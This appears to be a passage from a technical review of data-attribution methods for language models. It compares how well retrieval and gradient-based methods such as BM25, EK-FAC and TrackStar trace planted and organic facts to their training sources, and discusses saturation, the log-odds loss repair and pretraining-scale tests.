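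In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, a word search for a unique function name finds the sources directly. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) designed FakeWiki, the test set in *DataDignity*, to weaken such clues. It contains 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and concepts that do not exist. Three language models wrote the articles, and another check removed any whose title seemed to refer to something real.

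Each article has variants of three types:

- Paraphrases give the same facts in different words and a different order.
- Rewritten versions start from the test questions and answers and place those facts in a new context.
- Near-copies keep the topic, the name and much of the wording, but omit or change the facts that answer the questions.

The first two count as correct sources and the near-copies as errors. Li and colleagues continued pretraining nine open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on the articles and their variants. They then asked the models short questions about the articles and had each method find a source for the model's response. Recall@10 has a different meaning in this study. It is the percentage of questions for which at least one correct source appears among the top ten documents.

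The researchers asked each question in a plain form and in four altered forms. The table gives averages over the nine models. For each model and form of question, the baseline is the best of eleven text-retrieval methods.

| Form of the question | Best retrieval baseline | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Many content words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Placed inside a role or scenario | 42.9 | 62.5 |
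| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Rewritten to ask indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

Even on plain questions, the best baseline scores only 55.7, failing to find a source for more than four in ten. The average of 37.3 is much lower because four of the five question forms disguise the question. The paired tests used plain questions, so 55.7 is the fairer figure to compare with their results. These averages combine the effects of near-copies and paraphrases, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the near-copies.

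FakeWiki does not include BM25 among its eleven baselines, so we don't know whether it would fail there. The purely word-based baseline is MinHash, which estimates what proportion of their word sequences two texts share. It scored at most 0.1 on the two models for which the main results list every method. A short answer makes up a tiny part of a long article, so it would score badly on that measure even if the article contained it word for word. BM25 avoids this problem by weighting rare words. The study also tests no gradient method, so it does not show how well influence functions would work on the near-copies.

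The trained ranker is a small neural network that learns to match responses with documents, using the model's activations and text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage). Li and colleagues trained it on responses whose sources they knew, with near-copies as examples of what to reject, and tested it on articles that were not in its training data. It does better than the baselines partly because it was trained on this type of text. To train it the same way on organic facts, researchers would first need to know where a model learned many of them.

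### Look-alikes in ordinary text

An older study, *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024), found errors on organic text similar to those that distractors and near-copies cause on planted facts. It examined what three types of method return when they make mistakes.

BM25 confuses statements that use the same words. Given the claim that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million unique visitors a month, it correctly ranked a sentence that gave a figure of 221 million first. Its second choice gave 95 million, which contradicts the claim, and its third was about a franchise that had sold 26 million units. The texts come from revisions to Wikipedia, where old and new versions of a sentence often differ in a single number. They resemble FakeWiki's near-copies, but nobody wrote them to cause errors.

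TracIn favors sentences in which the blanked-out word matches the query's answer, even if they don't state the right fact. One query from FTRACE's organic set concerns the office of Comptroller of Maryland and has "Maryland" as its answer. TracIn's top two results were a sentence about an election for Comptroller and a list of American states where something is found, both with "Maryland" blanked out. TracIn also tends to miss a sentence that states the right fact when a different word is blanked out. FTRACE's original scoring prevented this second error by treating all versions of a sentence as one document.

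Representation similarity matches sentences by general subject. For the same query, it returned sentences on the mayor of Moscow, an embassy in Nicosia and the town council of Edmonton, all about public offices in particular places. Chen and colleagues note that similar sentences receive similar scores, so they tend to appear together in the ranking. If the first group is wrong, all the results near the top will therefore be wrong.

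They also measured accuracy on 100 of FTRACE's organic queries, using the same pool of 10,000 sentences for every query. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the sources and returns few other sentences. BM25 scored 0.40, TracIn 0.02 and representation similarity 0.01. The last two scores are consistent with the suspicion that FTRACE's shortlists had made those methods look more accurate than they were.

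Chen and colleagues propose FASTTRACK, which groups the sentences by topic and then uses a language model to check whether each candidate supports the fact. It scored 0.72. Some of its errors involve indirect evidence. For example, GPT-4 rejected a sentence about the Premier of Taiwan because it failed to match that title with President of the Executive Yuan, another name for the same office. Other apparent errors may come from faulty labels. One sentence labelled as a source for the same fact mentions only a former governor and vice president. Like BM25, FASTTRACK cannot identify which of the supporting sentences the model learned from.

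In these experiments, wording mattered more than the number of competing texts. BM25's accuracy on FTRACE fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased the queries. On the Wikipedia revisions, enlarging the pool from 10,000 to 100,000 texts lowered BM25's F1 score only from 0.55 to 0.53.

### Properties removed from natural text

Another way to get known sources is to leave the text natural and delete everything that could teach a particular property. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with four points of English grammar and a set of real-world facts. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the relevant sentences. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the deleted sentences had presumably taught the first model those answers.

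The models have 125 million or 356 million parameters, and the largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens. For each query, the researchers took a right and a wrong version of a sentence and ranked about five million training sentences by how much more each one favoured the right version. Precision@10 is the share of the top ten sentences that have the deleted property. The table gives the best result from Grad-Sim, TrackStar and K-FAC (a simpler relative of EK-FAC).

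| Property | Example | Queries | Best Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 69 | 86% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | 33 | 51% |
| Word order in "which" questions | "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 354 | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 52 | 35% |
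| Facts, Wikipedia | The same type of fact | 261 | 26% |

The same methods, run in the same way, thus range from 26% to 86% depending on what they have to find. A property can be hard to find even when its wording is fixed. Reflexive pronouns are a handful of words, and BM25 found them every time, but the best influence function managed 30%. Many of the other sentences the influence function returned were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "the boy hurt himself". Precision on reflexives was also higher for models trained on less text, perhaps because a model with more data draws on a wider range of related sentences.

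For facts in the Wikipedia model, the errors resemble those on planted text. Of the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each fact, 66% mentioned only one of the fact's two names and 19% mentioned both. About 22% had no verb, like the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Averaging helps the 12-token distractors in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark in much the same way, so short look-alikes seem to be a problem in natural text too.

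The facts were also hard to delete. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that contained both names, and for less common names they also removed sentences that contained only one. The Wikipedia model had learned 659 of the facts its corpus supports, and the model trained on the reduced corpus still learned 398 of these, or 60%. The filter may have missed some sentences that used an unlisted spelling. A model can also infer a fact from related ones, or guess an answer that is common for that type of question.

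Chance also affected the results, because the second model got 158 facts right that the first had got wrong. Some of the 261 facts in the table may have been lost by chance rather than because of the deletion. Even a perfect attribution method would score badly on the facts lost by chance, because no particular sentence taught them to the model, so 26% may understate how well the methods work.

### How much of the paired gaps this could explain

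Repetition is a poor explanation for the accuracy gaps in the paired tests. In both tests, planted facts had at least about six times as many sources as organic ones. If spreading a fact over more documents lowers recall, it lowered the planted scores more than the organic ones and made the gap look smaller. The extra sources do raise the planted scores in MRR, but this is because MRR scores only the highest-ranked correct source, and a fact with more sources has more chances for one to rank high.

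Look-alike text is a more plausible explanation for the gap. In DATE-LM, EK-FAC's gap in Recall@50 was 0.33 on one model and 0.40 on the other. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, distractors lowered the same method's score by between 0.15 and 0.53, so they could explain anywhere from about two-fifths of the DATE-LM gap to all of it. This estimate is rough because the measures and models differ, and nobody has counted the look-alikes in the organic sets.

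No such estimate is possible for cosine-based methods, because they did badly on the invented functions even without distractors. Grad-Sim found 12% of the sources when each function had ten documents. On DATE-LM's organic facts, which also have ten labelled sources each, it found between 13% and 26%, though its top 50 results counted instead of its top ten. Measured against the invented functions, Grad-Sim's accuracy gap would be about zero or negative. The size of a gap therefore depends heavily on which planted facts researchers use as the standard, and high scores on FTRACE's invented entities do not mean that planted facts are generally easy to trace.

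None of these planted sets reproduces the support that other text gives an organic fact. Without the documents about f7, a model would have no basis for predicting what f7 returns, but the Wikipedia model still got most of its facts right after the deletions.

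## Facts the model already predicts with confidence

An injected fact is new to the model when the experiment begins, but the model may have partly learned an organic fact from earlier text. Gradients shrink as a model becomes more confident, an effect called saturation, so prior knowledge alone could make organic facts harder to trace. Akyürek and colleagues suggested this as a reason for TracIn's poor results on organic facts, though their own checkpoint results fit the suggestion poorly. Yu and colleagues later found a more specific form of saturation within the training documents, and a correction for it that improves attribution for both kinds of fact.

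### Two different problems

If a model already knows a fact when fine-tuning starts, the query's gradient is close to zero at every fine-tuning checkpoint, so TracIn has almost no signal to measure. Akyürek and colleagues therefore limited their main results to facts learned during fine-tuning. Their second explanation for weak scores is that the model was pretrained on very similar sentences, so the credit for a fact may be spread over many documents, with little left for each fine-tuning example.

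If the model learned a fact in pretraining, it learned very little from a fine-tuning sentence that repeats the fact, so a low attribution score for that sentence is correct, even though it counts as an error under the labels. If the model did learn the fact from that sentence, but the researchers compute gradients only after the model has memorised it, a low score is an error in the attribution method.

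Only organic facts have the first problem. Planted facts can also have the second, saturation after learning, and perhaps more severely, because researchers often train on planted documents until the model has almost memorized them. Saturation therefore doesn't obviously favour planted facts.

### What the checkpoints show

If saturation hides the source of a fact, TracIn should become less accurate as the model becomes more confident. Akyürek and colleagues' single-checkpoint scores allow a rough test. They chose fine-tuning checkpoints at 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 steps so that the model's predictions improved by similar amounts between checkpoints. On facts learned during fine-tuning, TracIn's MRR (multiplied by 100) was 49.1, 47.3 and 48.7. These differences are smaller than the spread of three to five points across query draws, so there is no sign of a decline.

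Checkpoints from early in pretraining did better on the same facts, at 54.8, 63.0 and 60.3, as would be expected from saturation. But fine-tuning checkpoints did better on facts the model had already learned in pretraining, which is the opposite of what would be expected from saturation.

Akyürek and colleagues also cite TracIn's perfect score on their invented facts, but that set differs from the organic one in many ways besides prior knowledge. The score even counts against one version of the hypothesis, that learning a fact is enough to hide its source. TracIn used fine-tuning checkpoints on the invented facts too, and it found their sources even though the model had learned the facts well enough to answer most of the queries.

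The formulas may explain why a confident answer harms attribution less than expected. When the answer is a single token, a small query gradient shrinks every document's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. In the cosine version of TracIn, the length of the query gradient cancels out.

The model's confidence on a query matters more when researchers combine several queries into one score. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, keeps a confidence weight in its loss for this purpose. Sentence pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin count for little, since changes to the training data are less likely to affect them. For a single fact, the model's confidence in the words of each training document matters more than its confidence on the query.

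### How confidence changes a document's score

Developers usually train language models to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For one token, this is the negative logarithm of $p$, the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The negative log-odds loss instead compares $p$ with the probability left over for all other tokens:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p, \qquad L_{\text{LO}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

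Both losses depend on the parameters only through $p$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{LO}} = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p,$$

and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{LO}}.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is only $1-p$ times as long, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. This factor is 0.8 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so a token predicted with 99% confidence gets one-eightieth of the weight of a token predicted with 20% confidence. The log-odds gradient doesn't shrink as confidence rises. Yu and colleagues show that its length, measured on the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, is always between 1 and about 1.41.

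A document's gradient combines the gradients of all its tokens, each scaled by its own factor, so cross-entropy gives the most weight to tokens the model still predicts badly. In a document that taught the model a fact, the answer is likely to be one of the tokens the model now predicts best. The following made-up example has two documents of two tokens each.

| Document | Token | Probability | Log-odds score | Cross-entropy score |
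|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The answer | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.05 |
| Source | Another word | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Unrelated | A name | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Unrelated | Another word | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

With log-odds gradients, the source scores 5.1 and the unrelated document 0.6. With cross-entropy, the source scores 0.13 and the unrelated document 0.48, so the unrelated document ranks above the source.

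In Yu and colleagues' Controlled Attribution Benchmark, changing the loss from cross-entropy to log-odds moved one source from 582nd of 1,000 to first, and a document stating one of the routing rules from 1,499th of 1,500 to 12th. In documents of this second type, the highest-scoring words under cross-entropy were mostly object names, such as "suitcase", while under log-odds they were the words matching the answer, "Cedar" or "Birch".

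### Earlier remedies

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe part of this problem as a "low-loss penalty", which makes confidently predicted training examples look uninfluential because their gradients are short. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) corrects for this by rescaling every gradient to unit length, much as Grad-Sim does.

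Scaling gradients to unit length corrects for confidence in the document as a whole but doesn't change the relative weights of its tokens. In the example above, the source's gradient would still point mostly towards its other word, which has 80 times the weight of the answer. Results on the invented functions in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark support this. Grad-Sim, which already uses unit length, had an average recall of 0.08 with cross-entropy gradients and 0.99 with log-odds gradients.

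The log-odds gradient comes from TRAK. Park and colleagues chose it because the cross-entropy loss depends on the log-odds in the same simple way as in logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. This let them use the known formula for how removing one example changes a regression. That formula contains the factor $1-p$, because an example that the regression already fits well has little effect on the solution. TRAK applies the factor to each document, using the average probability of its tokens.

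The full regression formula also divides by a term that becomes small when an example largely determines its own fit. For memorised documents, dividing by this term would offset part of the penalty. Park and colleagues left it out because it made little difference in their experiments, but those experiments did not test documents that a language model had been trained to memorise.

Yu and colleagues noticed that TRAK sometimes did better without the $1-p$ factor, so they also applied log-odds gradients without it to other methods. This departs from the theory behind influence functions, in which the effect of giving a document more weight depends on the gradient of the training loss, here cross-entropy. A plausible defence is that $1-p$ at the end of training reflects how much the model still has to learn from a document, whereas fact tracing is meant to measure how much it has already learned.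 Whether this defence holds has to be tested for each kind of text.

### The repair on planted facts

Yu and colleagues combined the new loss with their remedy for dilution, top-token scoring, which averages only a document's ten highest-scoring tokens. Together, the two changes raised recall for six methods. The smallest gain was 35 percentage points, for TrackStar, and the largest was 72, for Grad-Dot. The table separates the effects of the two changes for three of the methods, with recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

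| Method and planted text | Original | Top ten tokens only | Log-odds only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grad-Dot** | | | | |
| Functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Routing rules | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| **EK-FAC** | | | | |
| Functions | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
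| Routing rules | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| **TrackStar** | | | | |
| Functions | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Routing rules | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

On the functions without distractors, the new loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It takes Grad-Dot from finding almost none of the sources to finding almost all of them. Missing information in the gradients explains little of the earlier failure, because the same gradients identify the right documents when weighted differently.

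With distractors, Grad-Dot needs both changes, because averaging over a long document dilutes the evidence that the new loss strengthens. TrackStar fails either way. It scales each document's gradient to unit length, which Yu and colleagues suspect favours short documents, though they did not test this.

The repair is much less effective on the routing rules, where the best method, EK-FAC, has an average recall of 0.55. Its recall ranges from 0.87 with five documents per rule to 0.20 with 30. Saturation and dilution therefore explain only part of the difficulty, even on planted text.

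These gains probably also overstate the repair's benefit somewhat, because the researchers found the repair on the same benchmark they used to measure it. Top-token scoring keeps a chosen number of tokens, and the best number was larger for the rules than for the functions. A developer tracing real facts would not know their sources, so they could not tune this number by checking recall.

### The repair on organic facts

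As an outside test, Yu and colleagues tried the repair on 50 facts from FTRACE's organic set in their retraining experiment. To avoid late flukes, they had chosen only facts the model already got right halfway through fine-tuning. Their rule for prior knowledge was looser than the original FTRACE study's. They checked only the model's first guess, so the right answer could have ranked second before fine-tuning.

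The table shows how much accuracy on the 50 facts fell after the largest deletion, which removed 11,522 training examples. Results are averaged over eight retraining seeds for the gradient methods and three for BM25. TRAK has no top-token version because its compression mixes the tokens together.

| Ranking | Fall, original scoring | Fall, log-odds only | Fall, both changes | Labelled sources deleted, original and final | Fall on other facts with the same relations, original and final |
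|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 points | 40 points | – | 13%, 24% | 4.2, 11.7 points |
| EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points | 46 points | 17%, 28% | 10.9, 13.9 points |
| Grad-Dot | 7 points | 22 points | 23 points | 8%, 18% | 3.1, 7.7 points |
| BM25 | 15 points | – | – | 76% | 2.4 points |

The new loss clearly helps on organic text too. At the largest deletion size, it increased the fall in accuracy by 32 points for TRAK, 16 for Grad-Dot and 15 for EK-FAC, with standard errors of three points or less. It also increased the fall for all three methods at both smaller deletion sizes. For example, deleting 5,000 items selected with TRAK lowered accuracy by 28 points with the new loss and 10 without it.

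Once the loss had changed, top-token scoring added very little. It raised EK-FAC's results by two to four points, depending on the size of the deletion, and changed Grad-Dot's by between −6 and +3 points. On the functions with distractors, however, top-token scoring had raised Grad-Dot's recall from 0.05 to 0.99.

The new rankings also do more damage to other facts with the same relations. Subtracting that wider loss leaves about 32 points for EK-FAC, 28 for TRAK, 15 for Grad-Dot and 13 for BM25. EK-FAC's lead over BM25, which could have been noise with the original scoring, is now about 19 points, well beyond BM25's standard error of 5 points. Grad-Dot's small lead over BM25 is still within that error.

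### Why the gains differ in size

The gains on planted and organic facts are not directly comparable, because one is in recall and the other in lost accuracy.

The share of deleted documents that FTRACE labels as sources allows a closer comparison with the planted facts. It is similar to the Recall@N used there, because the 50 facts have an average of 230 labelled examples each and the largest deletion removes about that many per fact. For Grad-Dot, this share rose by 10 points, far less than the 72-point rise on the planted facts. For EK-FAC, it rose by 11 points. Some of the difference must come from the labels, which miss many of the documents that the model learned from.

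The form of the text probably explains why top-token scoring matters so little in the organic test. A planted document about a function has around 240 tokens, and the original score averages over all of them. An FTRACE example is a single sentence with one gap, and the score uses the loss only on the missing words, which already leaves out much of the irrelevant text. The organic test therefore does not show that dilution is unimportant in ordinary documents, which are usually longer and have no marked answer.

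In the FTRACE test, Yu and colleagues also excluded from every score the two formatting tokens around each answer. The model predicts these tokens almost perfectly, and log-odds gradients would have given them full weight, like any other predictable token. Giving predictable tokens full weight did little harm in the functions test, because answer tokens were the only type that was much more common among the top-scoring tokens than elsewhere. Ordinary web pages contain far more predictable text, such as menus and copyright notices, and neither test measured how the new loss handles that much of it.

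The planted test identified a real fault, since correcting the loss made all three gradient methods better at finding influential documents in organic text. But it did not reliably predict how much each correction would help. In the planted test, top-token scoring looked essential wherever there were distractors, while dropping the confidence factor raised TRAK's average recall on the functions only from 0.36 to 0.37. That same change increased TRAK's effect on organic facts fivefold.

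The organic facts in this test were also learned in fine-tuning, over about five passes through the data. In pretraining, a model may see a document only once or twice and memorise much less of it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained an eight-billion-parameter model on web text and used it to compute TRAK's confidence factor for encyclopedia sentences. The factor ranged from 0.6 to 1.0, compared with less than 0.01 for the memorised documents about invented functions. Averages can hide individual tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, but saturation of whole documents seems much weaker in this pretrained model than in the planted test.

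Their results also suggest that confidence in the answer has only a small effect. TrackStar's MRR was 0.358 on facts the model predicted correctly and 0.379 on facts it got wrong. A plain dot product scored 0.055 and 0.086, a larger relative difference, while BM25 scored 0.59 on both. However, answering correctly is a loose measure of confidence. Chang and colleagues suspect saturation for the most common facts, which a model learns early in training. For facts mentioned more than 10,000 times, fewer of TrackStar's top-ranked documents stated the fact, though ambiguous queries also contributed.

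They also tried log-odds gradients, which gave an MRR of 0.293, compared with 0.295 for cross-entropy. But they multiplied each token's gradient by its confidence factor again, which turns it back into the cross-entropy gradient, so this did not test the repair. In a separate comparison, applying the factor once per document, as TRAK does, reduced MRR from 0.122 to 0.001. They did not try TrackStar without the factor, so the size of any benefit for facts learned in pretraining is still unknown.

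## Tracing facts learned during pretraining

The paired tests trace organic facts to small fine-tuning sets, but a language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. An auditor who wants to know where a finished model learned a fact would therefore usually have to search the pretraining text. In the largest experiment of this kind, Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages that an eight-billion-parameter model had trained on. Their method, TrackStar, put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 51.5% of the facts, compared with 84.5% for BM25. They planted no facts, so the experiment can't show how accuracy differs between planted and organic facts, and no other study appears to provide the missing measurement for planted facts.

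### How TrackStar searches a pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues pretrained three models, with 154 million, one billion and eight billion parameters. They trained each one on two passes through C4, a public collection of English web text with about 160 billion tokens. The facts come from T-REx, which also supplied FTRACE's organic set. The researchers wrote a prompt for each of 97 relations, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", then drew 5,415 facts, some rare in C4 and others very common. For every prompt, they traced the right answer, even when the model gave a wrong one. The largest model was wrong on about 29% of the prompts.

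TrackStar compares a passage with a query in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss. For a passage this covers every token, and for a query only the tokens of the answer.
2. Divide each component by its typical size, which the optimiser already estimates during training. This keeps a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the score.
3. Compress the result with random matrices, from billions of numbers to 65,536.
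4. Correct for curvature, which shrinks the directions in which many texts have large gradients.
5. Scale both results to unit length and take their dot product.

Write $V$ for the optimiser's estimate of the squared gradient, $P$ for the compression and $R$ for the curvature matrix. The score is then

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}},\qquad \text{TrackStar}(z,z_q)=\frac{G(z)^{\top}G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(z_q)\rVert}.$$

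The compression makes a full search possible. The method processes each passage only once and reuses the stored result for every later query, although the store for C4 takes up 87 terabytes.

The curvature matrix is the main new element. Earlier methods estimated it from training text alone, and their top results often only resembled the prompt. Every question about a country contains the words "is located in the following country:", so the gradients of these queries share a large component unrelated to the particular fact. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed in a second matrix, estimated from the queries, and set the mixture to shrink roughly the 1,000 strongest components the queries share.

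In a made-up example, the query's gradient is (10, 1), where the first component comes from the prompt's wording and the second from the fact. One passage imitates the wording and has the gradient (1, 0), while another states the fact and has the gradient (0, 1). Their cosines with the query are 0.995 and 0.10, so the passage imitating the wording ranks first. If the correction divides the first component by 20, the query becomes (0.5, 1), the cosines become 0.45 and 0.89, and the passage stating the fact ranks first.

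### The tail-patch test

A remove-and-retrain test is far too expensive for a model of this size, so Chang and colleagues used a cheaper substitute, which they call tail-patching:

1. Take the finished model and record the probability it gives to the right answer.
2. Train it for one more step on a single retrieved passage, with the same settings as in pretraining.
3. Record the probability again. The passage's score is the increase.
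4. Go back to the finished model and repeat with the next passage.
5. Average the scores over the top ten passages for each query, and then over all queries.

If one step raises the probability of "USA" from 20% to 21.5%, for example, the passage scores 1.5 percentage points.

The tail-patch test measures what a passage would teach the model now, which may differ from what it taught the model during pretraining. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that data which helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it. A passage that taught the model a fact early on could therefore have a tail-patch score near zero.

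The test also favours gradient methods over text search. The effect of one training step depends roughly on the dot product of the passage's gradient and the query's gradient, as in the derivation of TracIn. Gradient methods therefore rank passages by something close to a prediction of their tail-patch scores, which BM25 does not compute.

### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

Chang and colleagues ran two searches. The first ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with an average of 2.5 labelled sources per fact. It treated these sentences as training examples, although the model was trained on C4 and may never have seen many of them. Only the second search, which ranked all of C4, tested how well facts can be traced to pretraining data.

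Recall@10 in this study is the share of facts for which at least one passage stating the fact appears in the top ten. Gecko is a text-embedding model. The cosine with optimiser correction corresponds to the TracIn version that Akyürek and colleagues used, but uses only one checkpoint.

| Method | Wikipedia, MRR | Wikipedia, Recall@10 | Wikipedia, tail-patch | C4, MRR | C4, Recall@10 | C4, tail-patch |
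|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sources | – | – | +0.52 | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31 | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02 | – | – | – |
| Dot product, no corrections | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35 | – | – | – |
| Dot product, optimiser correction | – | – | – | 0.003 | 0.015 | +0.04 |
| Cosine, no corrections | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65 | – | – | – |
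| Cosine, ordinary curvature correction | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85 | – | – | – |
| Cosine, optimiser correction | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71 | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95 |
| Cosine, both corrections | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87 | – | – | – |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90 | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11 |

Scaling gradients to unit length makes the largest difference. Without it, many of the top-ranked passages are long and irrelevant, and the method finds almost nothing on C4. Using a curvature matrix that mixes in the queries accounts for most of the remaining improvement, from 0.295 to 0.365 on Wikipedia.

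BM25 and Gecko are much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raise the probability of the right answer more than twice as much as theirs do, and more than the labelled sources do. The built-in advantage of gradient methods could explain some of that lead. Chang and colleagues report no tail-patch score for random passages, but TRAK's passages state the fact so rarely that they are close to random, and their score is about zero. The increases for the other methods are therefore unlikely to come from extra training alone.

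Moving from Wikipedia to C4 raised BM25's MRR by almost 0.1 and lowered TrackStar's slightly. Web text repeats many facts, so a supporting passage should be easier to rank near the top on C4. TrackStar may not have benefited because C4 passages can run to 2,048 tokens, and a long passage dilutes the few tokens that matter, as Yu and colleagues found with planted text. The labels also differ, since for C4 a language model judged whether each passage supported the fact. A manual check found that its false positive rate was 13% and its false negative rate was 11%.

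TRAK's result confirms the earlier suspicion that shortlists inflate the scores of attribution methods. Its MRR was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 wrong candidates per query, as in earlier tests, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences.

TRAK's failure also suggests that the log-odds repair, which helped so much on fine-tuning data, may be harmful on pretraining text. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK's confidence factor for whole documents had little effect. The collapse in MRR when they stopped weighting each token by confidence must therefore come mostly from the full weight that log-odds gradients give to predictable tokens. However, TRAK doesn't scale its gradients to unit length, and a version that did might do better.

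TrackStar's retrieval scores depend more on prompt wording than BM25's do. With two other sets of prompts, TrackStar's MRR on Wikipedia fell from 0.365 to 0.331 and 0.299, while BM25's stayed between 0.59 and 0.62. TrackStar kept its lead in the tail-patch test with every set.

### What the influential passages contain

Chang and colleagues classified the top ten passages TrackStar retrieved from C4 for each fact by how they relate to it. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the retrieved passages state the fact, and another 40% match at least part of one of the names. Across all facts, 62% of the retrieved passages contain at least part of the answer.

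Many of the other influential passages seem to help the model make a good guess. Some illustrate the type of relation in the prompt. For "Disneyland is named after:", for example, the top passage states that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. Others may make the model favor common answers, such as "English" for a question about a language or "New York" for one about a city.

Personal names can also point to an answer. The model correctly answers that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's first result is a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor who campaigns on Ethiopian human rights, and its second is a comment on a song whose title contains both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu". The model's answer may come only from an association between the name and Ethiopia. If so, the model did not learn it from a passage stating where Shumye died, and the retrieval test penalises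 TrackStar for a correct trace.

A few results require an extra step of reasoning. The top passage for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema says he was born in Amsterdam, from which a model could guess Dutch. Other results are errors, such as a podcast listing about comics for the question of where Cadillac was founded. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages score highly because many small similarities add up.

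The researchers also traced the answers that their benchmark marked wrong. For 28.5% of these, TrackStar found at least one passage supporting the model's answer, often because the answer was actually right. For example, the benchmark lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, while the model said "actor". But only 7.1% of the passages retrieved for the answers marked wrong supported them, and a much larger share matched just part of a name. We would expect this if most of the errors are guesses.

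Guessing may also explain part of the accuracy gap in the paired tests. An Ethiopian name suggests a country or language, which can help a model guess facts about a person it has never read about, while a numbered name such as "entity-3300" gives it little basis for guessing.

### Larger models and longer training

TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and with the amount of training text. Chang and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they rely more on passages that actually state a fact, so the most influential passages are more often ones a reader would accept as sources.

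Larger models also answer more questions correctly. Before the researchers drew their sample, accuracy over all the facts was 16.3% for the smallest model, 28.0% for the middle one and 32.4% for the largest. This alone probably doesn't explain the trend, because TrackStar scored slightly higher on facts the largest model got wrong than on those it got right. The true trend may be steeper, because compressing to 65,536 numbers was nearly enough for the two smaller models, but the largest model's scores were still improving at that size.

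Still, the gap between the two kinds of passage is large at eight billion parameters, where one training step on a labelled source raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 points, against 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. The trend comes from only three models trained on the same corpus, so it is weak evidence about today's much larger ones. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues that used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

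### The missing paired test

Subtracting TrackStar's 0.365 from a score on FTRACE's invented facts or DATE-LM's altered ones would not give a meaningful accuracy gap. Methods in those tests ranked only a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, and the collapse in TRAK's score shows how much a larger pool can change the result. Scores also depend on the kind of text planted, since TrackStar did poorly even on the invented functions in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark. FTRACE's group of facts learned in pretraining doesn't provide a suitable comparison either, because the candidates there were fine-tuning examples on a shortlist.

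To measure the gap for pretraining, researchers would have to add documents containing injected facts to the pretraining text, then score the same attribution methods on injected and organic facts in the same model. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, though several have done parts of it.

Sindlinger and colleagues come closest to measuring the gap between injected and organic facts. They scored three gradient methods on facts learned in pretraining, and TrackStar did best, but all of their facts were organic. Li and colleagues used only injected facts and no gradient methods. *Hubble* (2025) offers models with texts inserted during pretraining, and its basic tests measure how well the models memorised those texts.

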